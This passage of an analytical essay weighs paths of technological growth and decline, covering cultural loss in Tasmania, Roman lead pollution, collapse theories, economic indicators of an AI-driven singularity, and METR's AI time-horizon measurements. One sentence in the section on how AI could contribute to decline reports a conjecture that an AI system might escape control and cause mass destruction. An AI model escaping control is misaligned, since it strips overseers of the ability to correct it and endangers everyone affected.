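Trials can also become faster without AI. In 2020, companies got covid-19 vaccines authorised within eleven months of the virus genome's publication by overlapping the stages of testing and starting production early. The immune response took as long as usual, but much of the usual delay came from waiting for money, volunteers and regulators.

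Construction takes time too, but factories can make equipment for more factories. If a group of automated factories needs two years to build a copy of itself, output can double every two years, or grow by 41% a year. The building time limits the growth rate, but growth remains exponential. A shortage of land or permits could make growth linear by allowing only a fixed number of new factories each year. Computing power also limits AI research, but companies can expand it by building more chip factories and power stations.

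Experiments are hardest to speed up when each depends on the result of the last. A plant breeder who can grow two generations a year gets twenty rounds of selection in a decade, however good the software that picks the parents. Yields rise linearly if each round adds the same amount, and the same is true of AI capabilities when rounds of training can't get any shorter. Better software can make each round of breeding more productive or replace some field trials with simulations. But a simulation is only as accurate as the measurements behind it, and measuring how a new plant does in a new climate still requires growing it there.

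## Decline and lost knowledge: a new dark age

In a decline, people lose technology they already had, and fewer things work than a generation earlier. A slow experiment or a shortage of volunteers can hold progress back without causing this loss.

Several other outcomes resemble a decline but differ from it. Growth of 0.1% a year feels like stagnation, but technology still improves. In Jones's Empty Planet, a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas but forgets none of the old ones. A deliberate pause in AI development holds back one technology, but existing models keep running and developers can resume when they choose. Extinction is permanent, whereas the survivors of a dark age may recover.

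Losses can enter the growth law as a second term:

dA/dt = kA^p − mA

where m is the share of technology that would disappear each year without fresh effort. When p is below 1, gains and losses balance at a certain level of technology, and a society with fewer inventors or teachers (a smaller k) can sustain only a lower level. At p = ½, halving k cuts the sustainable level to a quarter. When p is above 1, the balance point becomes a tipping point. Technology above it accelerates, while technology below it shrinks towards zero, so the feedback behind hyperbolic growth can also make a large enough shock worse.

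### Skills that a small population cannot keep

A society can lose useful skills even if its people are as clever as their ancestors. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, imagines N people who each try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. The typical learner falls short by an amount α. But results vary by an amount β, and through luck or experiment a few learners end up better than the person they copied. The average change in skill per generation is

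Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from copying the best of N people, and it grows with N because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional learner. Skill improves only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), so the ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The table shows what happens when a pool of 4,000 learners shrinks to 800, with changes in units of β.

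| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.3 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.7 |

The two easier skills keep improving, but more slowly. The skill with difficulty 8 stops improving and starts to decay, and people end up with a simpler substitute that they can pass on reliably.

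Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmania, one of the sea-isolated regions Kremer compared, had so few kinds of tool. About 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. Henrich puts the pool of learners for a given skill at about 800, after leaving out children, the old and whichever sex did not practise it. The Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

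Some of the difference seems to come from losses. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 500 years later. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts.

A harsh climate doesn't explain the pattern well. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived further from the equator than the Tasmanians and hunted similar animals, yet they made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. They were also at least twice as numerous and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

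### Objections to the Tasmanian case

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his Tasmanian example. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one took little more than breaking a bone and rubbing it on a rough surface. After abandoning bone points, the Tasmanians still wove baskets and built bark canoes, which are harder to make. Henrich counted the loss of fishing among the most striking changes, but this loss is also in doubt, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals.

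Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people in small societies learn from the most skilled person. Many learn mainly from their parents, and if everyone did so, population size would make no difference. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model already allows for a mixture of the two. If learners copy the most skilled person only a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skills change a tenth as fast, but the threshold population size stays the same. The objection therefore holds only if people never learn from anyone more skilled than their parents, which is hard to believe.

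Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause, and six found no effect of population size. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had found an effect in a sample of 40 farming and herding societies, where the larger groups had more varied and more complex tools (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Henrich and colleagues say that the studies that found no effect counted the wrong population, because a small group that trades ideas with its neighbours belongs to a larger pool of learners.

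Experiments are also inconclusive. Some small groups lose skills in the laboratory, but in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who folded paper planes improved over the generations when they had one earlier plane to study but not when they had two or four, perhaps because they couldn't keep track of so many designs. The model describes a possible way to lose technology, but Tasmania is weak evidence that this happened on a large scale.

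### The Roman decline in Greenland's ice

The Roman Empire left a better record of decline. Smelters extracting silver from lead ore released lead into the air. The wind carried some of it more than 4,600 kilometres to Greenland, where each year's snow buried a thin layer. A research team took more than 21,000 measurements of lead and other chemicals from ice that formed between 1100 BC and AD 800. An earlier study had used only 18 lead measurements for the same period.

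According to the University of Oxford's *Lead pollution in Greenland ice shows rise and fall*, lead emissions in the first two centuries of the Roman Empire were almost four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They fell when the Antonine Plague, probably smallpox, arrived in AD 165. They didn't recover for more than 500 years, though the plague itself lasted at least 15.

Peat bogs show a similar pattern. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compares the lead in 19 bogs across Europe with ores from known mining districts. Its index of mining pollution peaks between 50 BC and AD 250, falls in late antiquity and the early Middle Ages, and rises again after about 1000. In a bog in central France, however, the index was higher in the early Middle Ages than in Roman times. The index is a rough measure,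 but this difference suggests the decline was uneven even within western Europe.

Lead pollution measures activity, which can fall without any loss of knowledge. Mines may run out of good ore, or rulers may put less silver in their coins. Smiths can also melt down old metal instead of smelting new ore. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* raises this problem for the early metal ages, though it acknowledges that recycling may pollute as much as smelting.

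Some skills did disappear. Potters in Britain stopped using the wheel in the fifth century, and it did not return for more than two hundred years, though people elsewhere in the former Empire never gave it up. The ice is therefore strong evidence of a long economic decline but only indirect evidence of lost knowledge.

### Diminishing returns and overshoot

Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* gives a general explanation of why societies collapse. As Bostrom summarises it, societies secure food, energy and other resources by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, roads, armies and colonies. Eventually each addition brings less benefit than the one before. A society faces collapse if it can't cut back when its complexity takes too many resources to maintain.

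Diminishing returns explain why a society becomes vulnerable better than they explain why it falls. Suppose, for example, that each new layer of administration uses 1 unit of output a year, and that successive layers bring in 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 units. The fourth layer brings in less than it uses, but all four together still bring in 6.5 units and use only 4. This society is poorer than it could be and has less to spare when a war or bad harvest comes, but it needn't collapse.

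The Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* (1972) looked for physical limits instead. Dennis Meadows's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model in which population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution affect one another, often after long delays. In the model's standard run, resources become so costly to extract that too little investment is left for everything else, and output and population fall during the twenty-first century.

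Growth brings such limits closer than they seem. A stock of 1,000 units lasts 100 years if people use 10 units a year, but only 46 years if use grows by 3% a year. With that growth, doubling the stock adds only 19 years. Use is highest right before the stock runs out, which is why the model predicts an overshoot and a fall instead of a plateau. In reality, rising prices would encourage people to use less and look for substitutes before the stock ran out.

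Later comparisons with data have not settled whether the model is right. In 2021, the researcher Gaya Herrington found that the data most closely matched two of its scenarios, one in which pollution causes a collapse and one in which rapid technological progress leaves only a moderate decline. The scenarios had barely begun to diverge by then, so a good match with the growth phase is weak evidence of what comes next. The cost estimates for climate change that Bostrom cites make a general decline look unlikely. The British government's Stern Review put the harm from unchecked warming at 5% to 20% of consumption per person, and about eleven years of 2% growth would make up for a 20% loss. But we can infer little from such an average about the risk of a sudden breakdown.

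Roodman found that overshoot can also follow from hyperbolic growth. One variant of his model adds natural resources as a fifth input, alongside labour, capital, skills and technology. Sunlight slowly renews these resources, and production uses them up. Because they are plentiful at first, growth explodes a thousand years earlier than in the version without them. The economy then exhausts its resources, and output crashes.

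In the model, each unit of output does the same harm throughout, so people never respond to mounting damage, for example by switching to cleaner energy. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, but it shows that the acceleration in the historical data is compatible with a later crash.

### Collapse that repeats

In Bostrom's "recurrent collapse" scenario, a global civilisation falls, survivors rebuild it, and the new one falls too, over many cycles. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that know about the danger, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom therefore expects the cycles to end eventually, in extinction, a lasting civilisation or a transformation of the human condition. If each cycle had a 20% chance of being the last, the chance of continuing beyond ten cycles would be about 11%.

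The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, considered the alternatives in his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). He still thought a singularity the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. If there were no singularity, he expected an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which programmers never learn to make good use of faster computers. Large software projects fail, demand for better chips disappears, and hardware stops improving before it reaches physical limits.

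Vinge sketched three possible futures after that:

- In "A Return to MADness", the great powers again threaten each other with mutual assured destruction, and a nuclear war ends civilisation.
- In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully and everyone reaches a high standard of living.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation goes through repeated disasters and recoveries.

He found the third much more plausible than the second, but admitted that "we know almost nothing about such cycles". The Age of Failed Dreams looks unlikely in its original form now that software can prove theorems and write programs. The other scenarios don't depend on software failing. A war, for example, could interrupt progress whether AI is advancing quickly or not at all.

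### How AI could contribute to a decline

The most direct route to decline is a catastrophe. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, suggest that an AI system might escape control and cause mass destruction, or that AI might speed up the development of dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology. They think such disasters would be more likely than natural ones to destroy farming or industry. Existing nuclear arsenals could destroy much of civilisation, but it is conjecture that AI would cause or worsen such a disaster, because nothing similar has happened.

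Dependence on systems that few people understand is a slower danger. Vinge pointed out that human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, while a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same place at once. Extra safeguards may not help. Bostrom cites sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that they complicate a system and so create new ways for it to fail.

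There is good evidence that failures can spread through shared software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The recovery is also evidence of resilience. Most services were back within days because engineers understood the fault and could remove it by hand. A longer breakdown would require a fault that nobody could diagnose in systems that nobody could replace, and there is no example of that on a national scale.

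AI could also weaken human expertise. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also doesn't show whether practice would restore the skill.

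Training matters more in the long run than the skills of people already at work. If a profession with 40-year careers and an even spread of ages stopped taking newcomers, half its members would retire within 20 years and the last within 40. In Henrich's model, a complex skill could start to decay much earlier, when too few people still practised it. However, the model assumes that people learn by copying an expert. Written instructions, recordings and AI tutors could make copying more accurate and reduce the number of learners needed.

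A loss of expertise becomes a loss of technology only if the AI systems also stop working. Few people can do long division as quickly as clerks once did, but society is no worse at arithmetic. For AI to cause a dark age this way, people would have to lose important skills, then lose the AI systems before they could relearn those skills. The Polish study supports a small part of the first step, and the rest is speculation.

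### Copies, survivors and rebuilding

Bostrom observes that every collapse in history was local. Other advanced societies carried on, and today thousands of libraries and data centres around the world hold copies of the same knowledge. In Henrich's terms, the pool of learners now includes most of humanity. In the simulations in *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers*, even groups in sparse populations kept complex skills as long as they adopted ideas from distant groups at least as fast as they lost their own.

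Global connections also carry risks, because one failure can affect every country that relies on the same few chip factories or the same software. Digital copies are useless without working computers, and a printed manual can't replace years of practice. But a decline in one region no longer has to reduce what humanity knows, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that what happened to Rome could happen worldwide.

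After a global disaster, farming would probably return. Baum and colleagues note that survivors would have better crops than the first farmers had, and would know that farming works. But the climate might still delay its return for a long time. People as capable as us have lived through about three warm periods between ice ages in the past 300,000 years, but developed farming in only one.

Industry is less certain to return. It arose independently only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about how much that owed to cheap coal, high wages or the scientific revolution. Survivors would lack easily mined coal and rich ores, but they could recover steel from ruined cities and generate electricity from rivers, and they would know from the ruins that industry was possible. Baum and colleagues think there is a substantial chance that industry would never return, and tentatively expect later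 civilisations to be smaller than ours. They drew their probability curves by hand to emphasise the uncertainty of their estimates.

Estimates of the smallest human population that could survive for many generations range from 150 to 40,000 people. A group of survivors near the lower end might avoid dying out, but by Henrich's formula it would lose all but the simplest skills unless it had books or contact with other groups.

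### Signs of a real decline

Output also falls in a recession, but factories stand idle and workers keep most of their skills, so production recovers when people start spending again. In a real decline, production can't recover even when spending does. Decline is therefore easier to detect by measuring the best that people can do than by measuring how much they produce. Examples of such measures are crop yields in years of normal weather, the smallest features that factories can make on a chip, and survival after a standard operation. If several of these got worse in many countries and didn't recover when the economy did, that would be strong evidence of decline.

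Another sign is an industry taking machines apart for spares because nobody can make new parts, or returning to a simpler method because the better one has failed, not merely because the simpler one is cheaper. A fall in the number of people who can do an essential job unaided, or in the number training for it, would give earlier warning. For jobs that depend on AI, employers could regularly test how well staff perform without it, as the Polish researchers in effect did.

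The loss of one product is weak evidence of general technological decline. Until 2003, passengers could fly from London to New York on Concorde in about three and a half hours, half the time it takes today. Airlines gave it up because it was expensive to run, while other aircraft continued to improve.

People can miss a slow loss because they get used to it when each step is small compared with the usual ups and downs, which the geographer Jared Diamond calls "creeping normalcy". If crop yields fell by 0.5% a year but varied by several percent with the weather, farmers would see almost as many good years as bad ones, yet after 30 years they would have lost 14%. A sudden loss can also mislead people by looking temporary. Anyone measuring lead pollution in AD 175 would have seen the effects of an epidemic, but could have learned only over the following decades that pollution wasn't returning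 to its old level.

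## What economic data show so far

If AI were pushing an economy towards explosive growth, official statistics should eventually show output growing faster each year and a larger share of income going to the owners of machines. American data are the best place to look, because the United States publishes detailed figures and has much of the world's AI investment.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) models an economy that runs on labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. In the main example, the number of workers stays constant, information capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25. Because the elasticity is above 1, companies spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it improves. Information capital also helps produce more of itself,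 so growth speeds up and becomes explosive after about 70 years.

Hanson notes in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the pace of invention never changes. The growth rate never becomes infinite, but it rises exponentially once nearly all production comes from information capital, as in Moravec's double exponential. The economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, which doubles output in less than four years.

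Nordhaus tested for signs of this future in a 2015 draft of the paper:

| Sign of a coming singularity | American data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Failed |
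| The capital stock grows faster than output | Grew slightly slower | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Failed |
| Consumers spend more of their money on fast-improving products | Slightly less | Failed |

Even the two tests that passed gave distant dates. In the model, growth reaches 20% a year when capital earns about 80% of all income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

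These dates come from extending straight lines, although the model predicts a slow start followed by a steep rise. One participant in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. That model depends most on the elasticity of substitution, and Nordhaus could not reliably tell whether its value for capital and labour as a whole is above or below 1. The tests are therefore much better evidence that growth was not accelerating by 2014 than that it would not accelerate before 2100.

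Statistics might also miss some of the benefits of new technology. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77% of information technology, so any gains from those purchases would show up in the businesses' output. Consumers' purchases were about 2.5% of the economy, so if official figures understated the improvement in these products by 10% a year, they would understate overall productivity growth by 0.25 percentage points. (The draft says 0.025, which appears to be a slip.) An error of that size could hide a modest rise in productivity growth, but not an explosive one.

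### The same indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of Nordhaus's indicators and adds others. It leaves out the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower it. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but if machines became productive enough, each unit of capital would produce more and the ratio would fall. The failure of his test based on this ratio may therefore be weak evidence about a singularity.

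The tracker compares each indicator with simulations in which it fluctuates around its 2010 level. Evidence for a transformation is "mild" if the latest figure is higher than at least 80% of the simulations, and "strong" if it is higher than at least 95%. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |
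| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, total factor productivity, output per hour and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital along its supply chain |

Six of the twelve indicators showed mild or strong evidence of transformation, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none pointed the other way. But both strong ratings went to indicators that have continued an old upward trend. The simulations hold that trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can get a strong rating without speeding up. Output and productivity, which would have to accelerate in any explosion, behaved much as usual. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

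We would expect capital's share of income to rise if machines were replacing workers, but it was already rising in the early 2000s, long before modern AI, and Nordhaus could not identify the cause. His measure includes depreciation, mineral royalties and business proprietors' income as well as profit. Some economists suspect that housing or measurement errors explain much of the increase.

### Building data centres and using AI

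The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That was the fastest pace since 2023. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter itself.

Quarterly growth varies too much for a single quarter to show an acceleration. U.S. growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025, 0.2% in the fourth and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was only 3.4%. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports early estimates of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

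AI contributed to US economic growth in the third quarter, but largely through construction and equipment. Companies' spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and their spending on software at 9.6%, according to the first estimate reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) also credits tax cuts and refunds, which kept consumers spending.

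A building boom adds to economic growth while companies keep increasing their spending. If spending on data centres rises from 1% of output to 1.5% in a year, it adds half a percentage point to that year's growth, if nothing else changes. If spending then stays at 1.5%, it adds almost nothing to growth, even though companies are still building data centres. One economist quoted by the Kansas Press Association expects AI investment to slow in 2027.

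The boom also adds less to American output than companies spend on it, because statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on foreign chips, output rises by only $40 million. Niu (2026), on the Chinese financial news site CFi, reports that foreign trade subtracted 3.21 percentage points from third-quarter growth. Many of the chips and servers for American data centres are imported, but so are many goods unrelated to AI.

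If AI makes workers more productive, output per hour should rise. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, told Fortune (2026) that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the past decade. He said that earlier investment in AI was beginning to pay off, but that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm a trend.

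Growth of 2.7% a year would double output per hour in 26 years, while 1.4% would raise it by about 44%, a large difference for living standards. The faster growth in 2025 could be an early benefit of AI, but output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment or when demand keeps staff busy. Total factor productivity excludes the effect of extra equipment, and the Stanford tracker showed no break in it by July.

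*Equations of Motion for an Economy* (Nachtrieb, 2026) suggests looking instead at whether a dollar's worth of new capital becomes more productive. In 75 years of American data it never did, although automation, computers and the internet made capital cheaper relative to output. If AI raised the productivity of new capital by 1% a year, economic growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical life of capital. Large-scale use of AI is too recent for this test.

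### The interest-rate test

Unlike output statistics, which describe the past, interest rates depend on what people expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now. If many people think this way, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Expecting extinction has the same effect, because people have less reason to save money they don't expect to live to spend.

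A standard formula makes the first half of the argument more precise:

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and θ measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%.

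Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. In survey data from several countries, they also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

How much the test can rule out depends on how likely people think an explosion is. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that by the time a 30-year bond pays out, either everyone will be so rich that the money means almost nothing to them or nobody will be alive to receive it. The bond is then worth about 20% less today, which raises its yearly return by only 0.7 percentage points. The table shows the largest percentage-point rise this effect can cause if rates would otherwise stay the same.

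| Chance of explosive growth or extinction before the bond pays out | 10-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 23 | 7.7 |

Low long-term rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't consider an explosion nearly certain. But investors could still see a 10% or 20% chance of one, because government borrowing, inflation and central banks can easily move rates by as much as a chance of that size would.

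The link between growth and saving has also drawn objections. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to treatments that added decades to life, for example, people might save more to afford them. People who fear extinction might also keep saving, since the money would be useful if everyone survived. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) also considers a motive to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, but concludes that interest rates could rise well before any breakthrough. In that model, households compete for wealth because it determines how much AI labour they will control.

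Real rates have risen recently. The Stanford tracker rated the ten-year real rate on US government bonds as neutral in its June 2026 version and as mild evidence in July, describing rates as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". A ten-year rate reflects expectations only until 2036. Borrowing to build data centres can also raise rates whether or not they lead to explosive growth, so a rise is harder to interpret than no rise.

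### What forecasters expect

Forecasters expect large effects from AI, mostly over decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, that April and May. They forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two figures gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

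The survey also asked how important AI would be by 2040. On average, experts put the chance that it would be about as important as electricity at 35%, as agriculture at 24% and as the rise of humans at 11%. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer.

The surveyed experts were probably still too cautious about the near term. When the survey began, the best AI model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

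Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the end of the year, 3.5 and 3 hours respectively. That model had passed the public's figure more than seven months before the year ended. The groups disagreed more about tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete these with 80% reliability by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

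Such rapid progress is a reason to suspect that forecasts of AI capability are too low. It is a weaker reason to distrust forecasts of economic growth, because AI that performs better on software tasks doesn't raise output until companies use it. Economists can also take the possibility of an explosion seriously without seeing it in the data. Brynjolfsson helped organise the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement signed by sixteen Nobel laureates. It warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It came out twelve days after his lab's tracker found no decisive evidence of such a transformation.

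### Which paths fit the data

The data count most clearly against the claim that explosive output growth has already begun. They also show no sign of a general decline in the United States, where output and productivity are both rising. One year of faster productivity growth is consistent with linear, exponential or population-bounded growth, and with an S-curve whose ceiling is far above today's level.

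Growth could still explode later, because output can lag far behind what AI can do. Companies need time to reorganise their work, and in weak-link models the tasks that AI can't do hold back total output for decades. A fast-growing industry also has little effect on total growth while it is small. If AI services made up 0.3% of output and doubled every year while everything else grew by 2%, total output would grow by only about 2.3% in the first year.

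| Year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 9.9% |

An industry may stop doubling long before year six, and some of its sales may replace other production instead of adding to it. But growth in the first three years would be hard to tell from an ordinary upswing, even if the doubling continued.

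## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Improvements in AI appear in tests of models long before they appear in economic output. These tests show that AI has improved faster since 2024 than it did before, but there is disagreement about how much faster and whether the pace is still rising. Two measures go back far enough to show a trend. METR's time horizon is measured in hours of skilled human work, which anyone can understand, but it mainly covers software. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many more kinds of test, but nobody can say what a one-point gain means in practice.

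### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with a program that marks an attempt as a success or a failure. Software engineers try the tasks while METR times them, usually about four attempts per task, and the average time of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt each task several times without help, and METR doesn't count how long they take.

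Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR describes the decline by fitting a curve for each model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same factor. The time horizon is the length at which p is 50%, or 2^(a/b). For example, if a model solves 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, its curve crosses 50% at one hour. Its 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is fifteen minutes.

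This calculation of time horizons does not use release dates. As *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out, the exponential appears only when the horizons are plotted against those dates, so it is a finding rather than an assumption.

### The doubling time since March 2025

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

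| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row combines their old results with new results for later models.)

On both the old and new sets of tasks, the time horizon grows faster when measured from a later start date, so its growth has sped up. But switching to the new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, for largely the same models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

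*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months by November 2026. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. The horizon grew from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 27 hours, which is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed again, but it suggests that the horizon has kept growing at roughly the fast pace it reached in 2024. The doubling time shows no sign of still getting shorter, as it would on a hyperbola.

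The growth rate in this trend is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate.

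An error that affects only the long tasks would be more serious. If stronger engineers tried the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Measurements are also scarcest for long tasks. In January, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### What a longer horizon means

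METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. The October re-analysis, which covers 26 AI models, estimates this relationship from the data and finds that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's graph.

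The correction matters most for GPT-4-era models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and hardly changes the horizons of the latest models. The re-analysis doesn't dispute the exponential trend. It also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's graph is therefore a good record of models' ability at these tasks, even where the horizon lengths are wrong.

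The relationship may not continue beyond the longest current tasks, which take people up to about 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch between a day and a month, a small gain in ability could produce a very large increase in the horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of four hours mostly solves the same four-hour tasks each time and fails the others, rather than having an even chance on each one. All of a model's attempts at a task have the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected from METR's formula if every attempt were independent. Running the model many times therefore helps less than one might expect from the 50% figure.

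Even an infinite horizon would mean only perfect reliability at the kinds of task in the test. Ord notes that another system could still be much more capable, even at similar work, by solving harder problems with less computing power. He adds that the horizon measures duration, not speed, so there is little reason to expect an infinite one to make rounds of AI research much shorter.

The tests also leave out much of ordinary work. For the November update, METR added tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found that the models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

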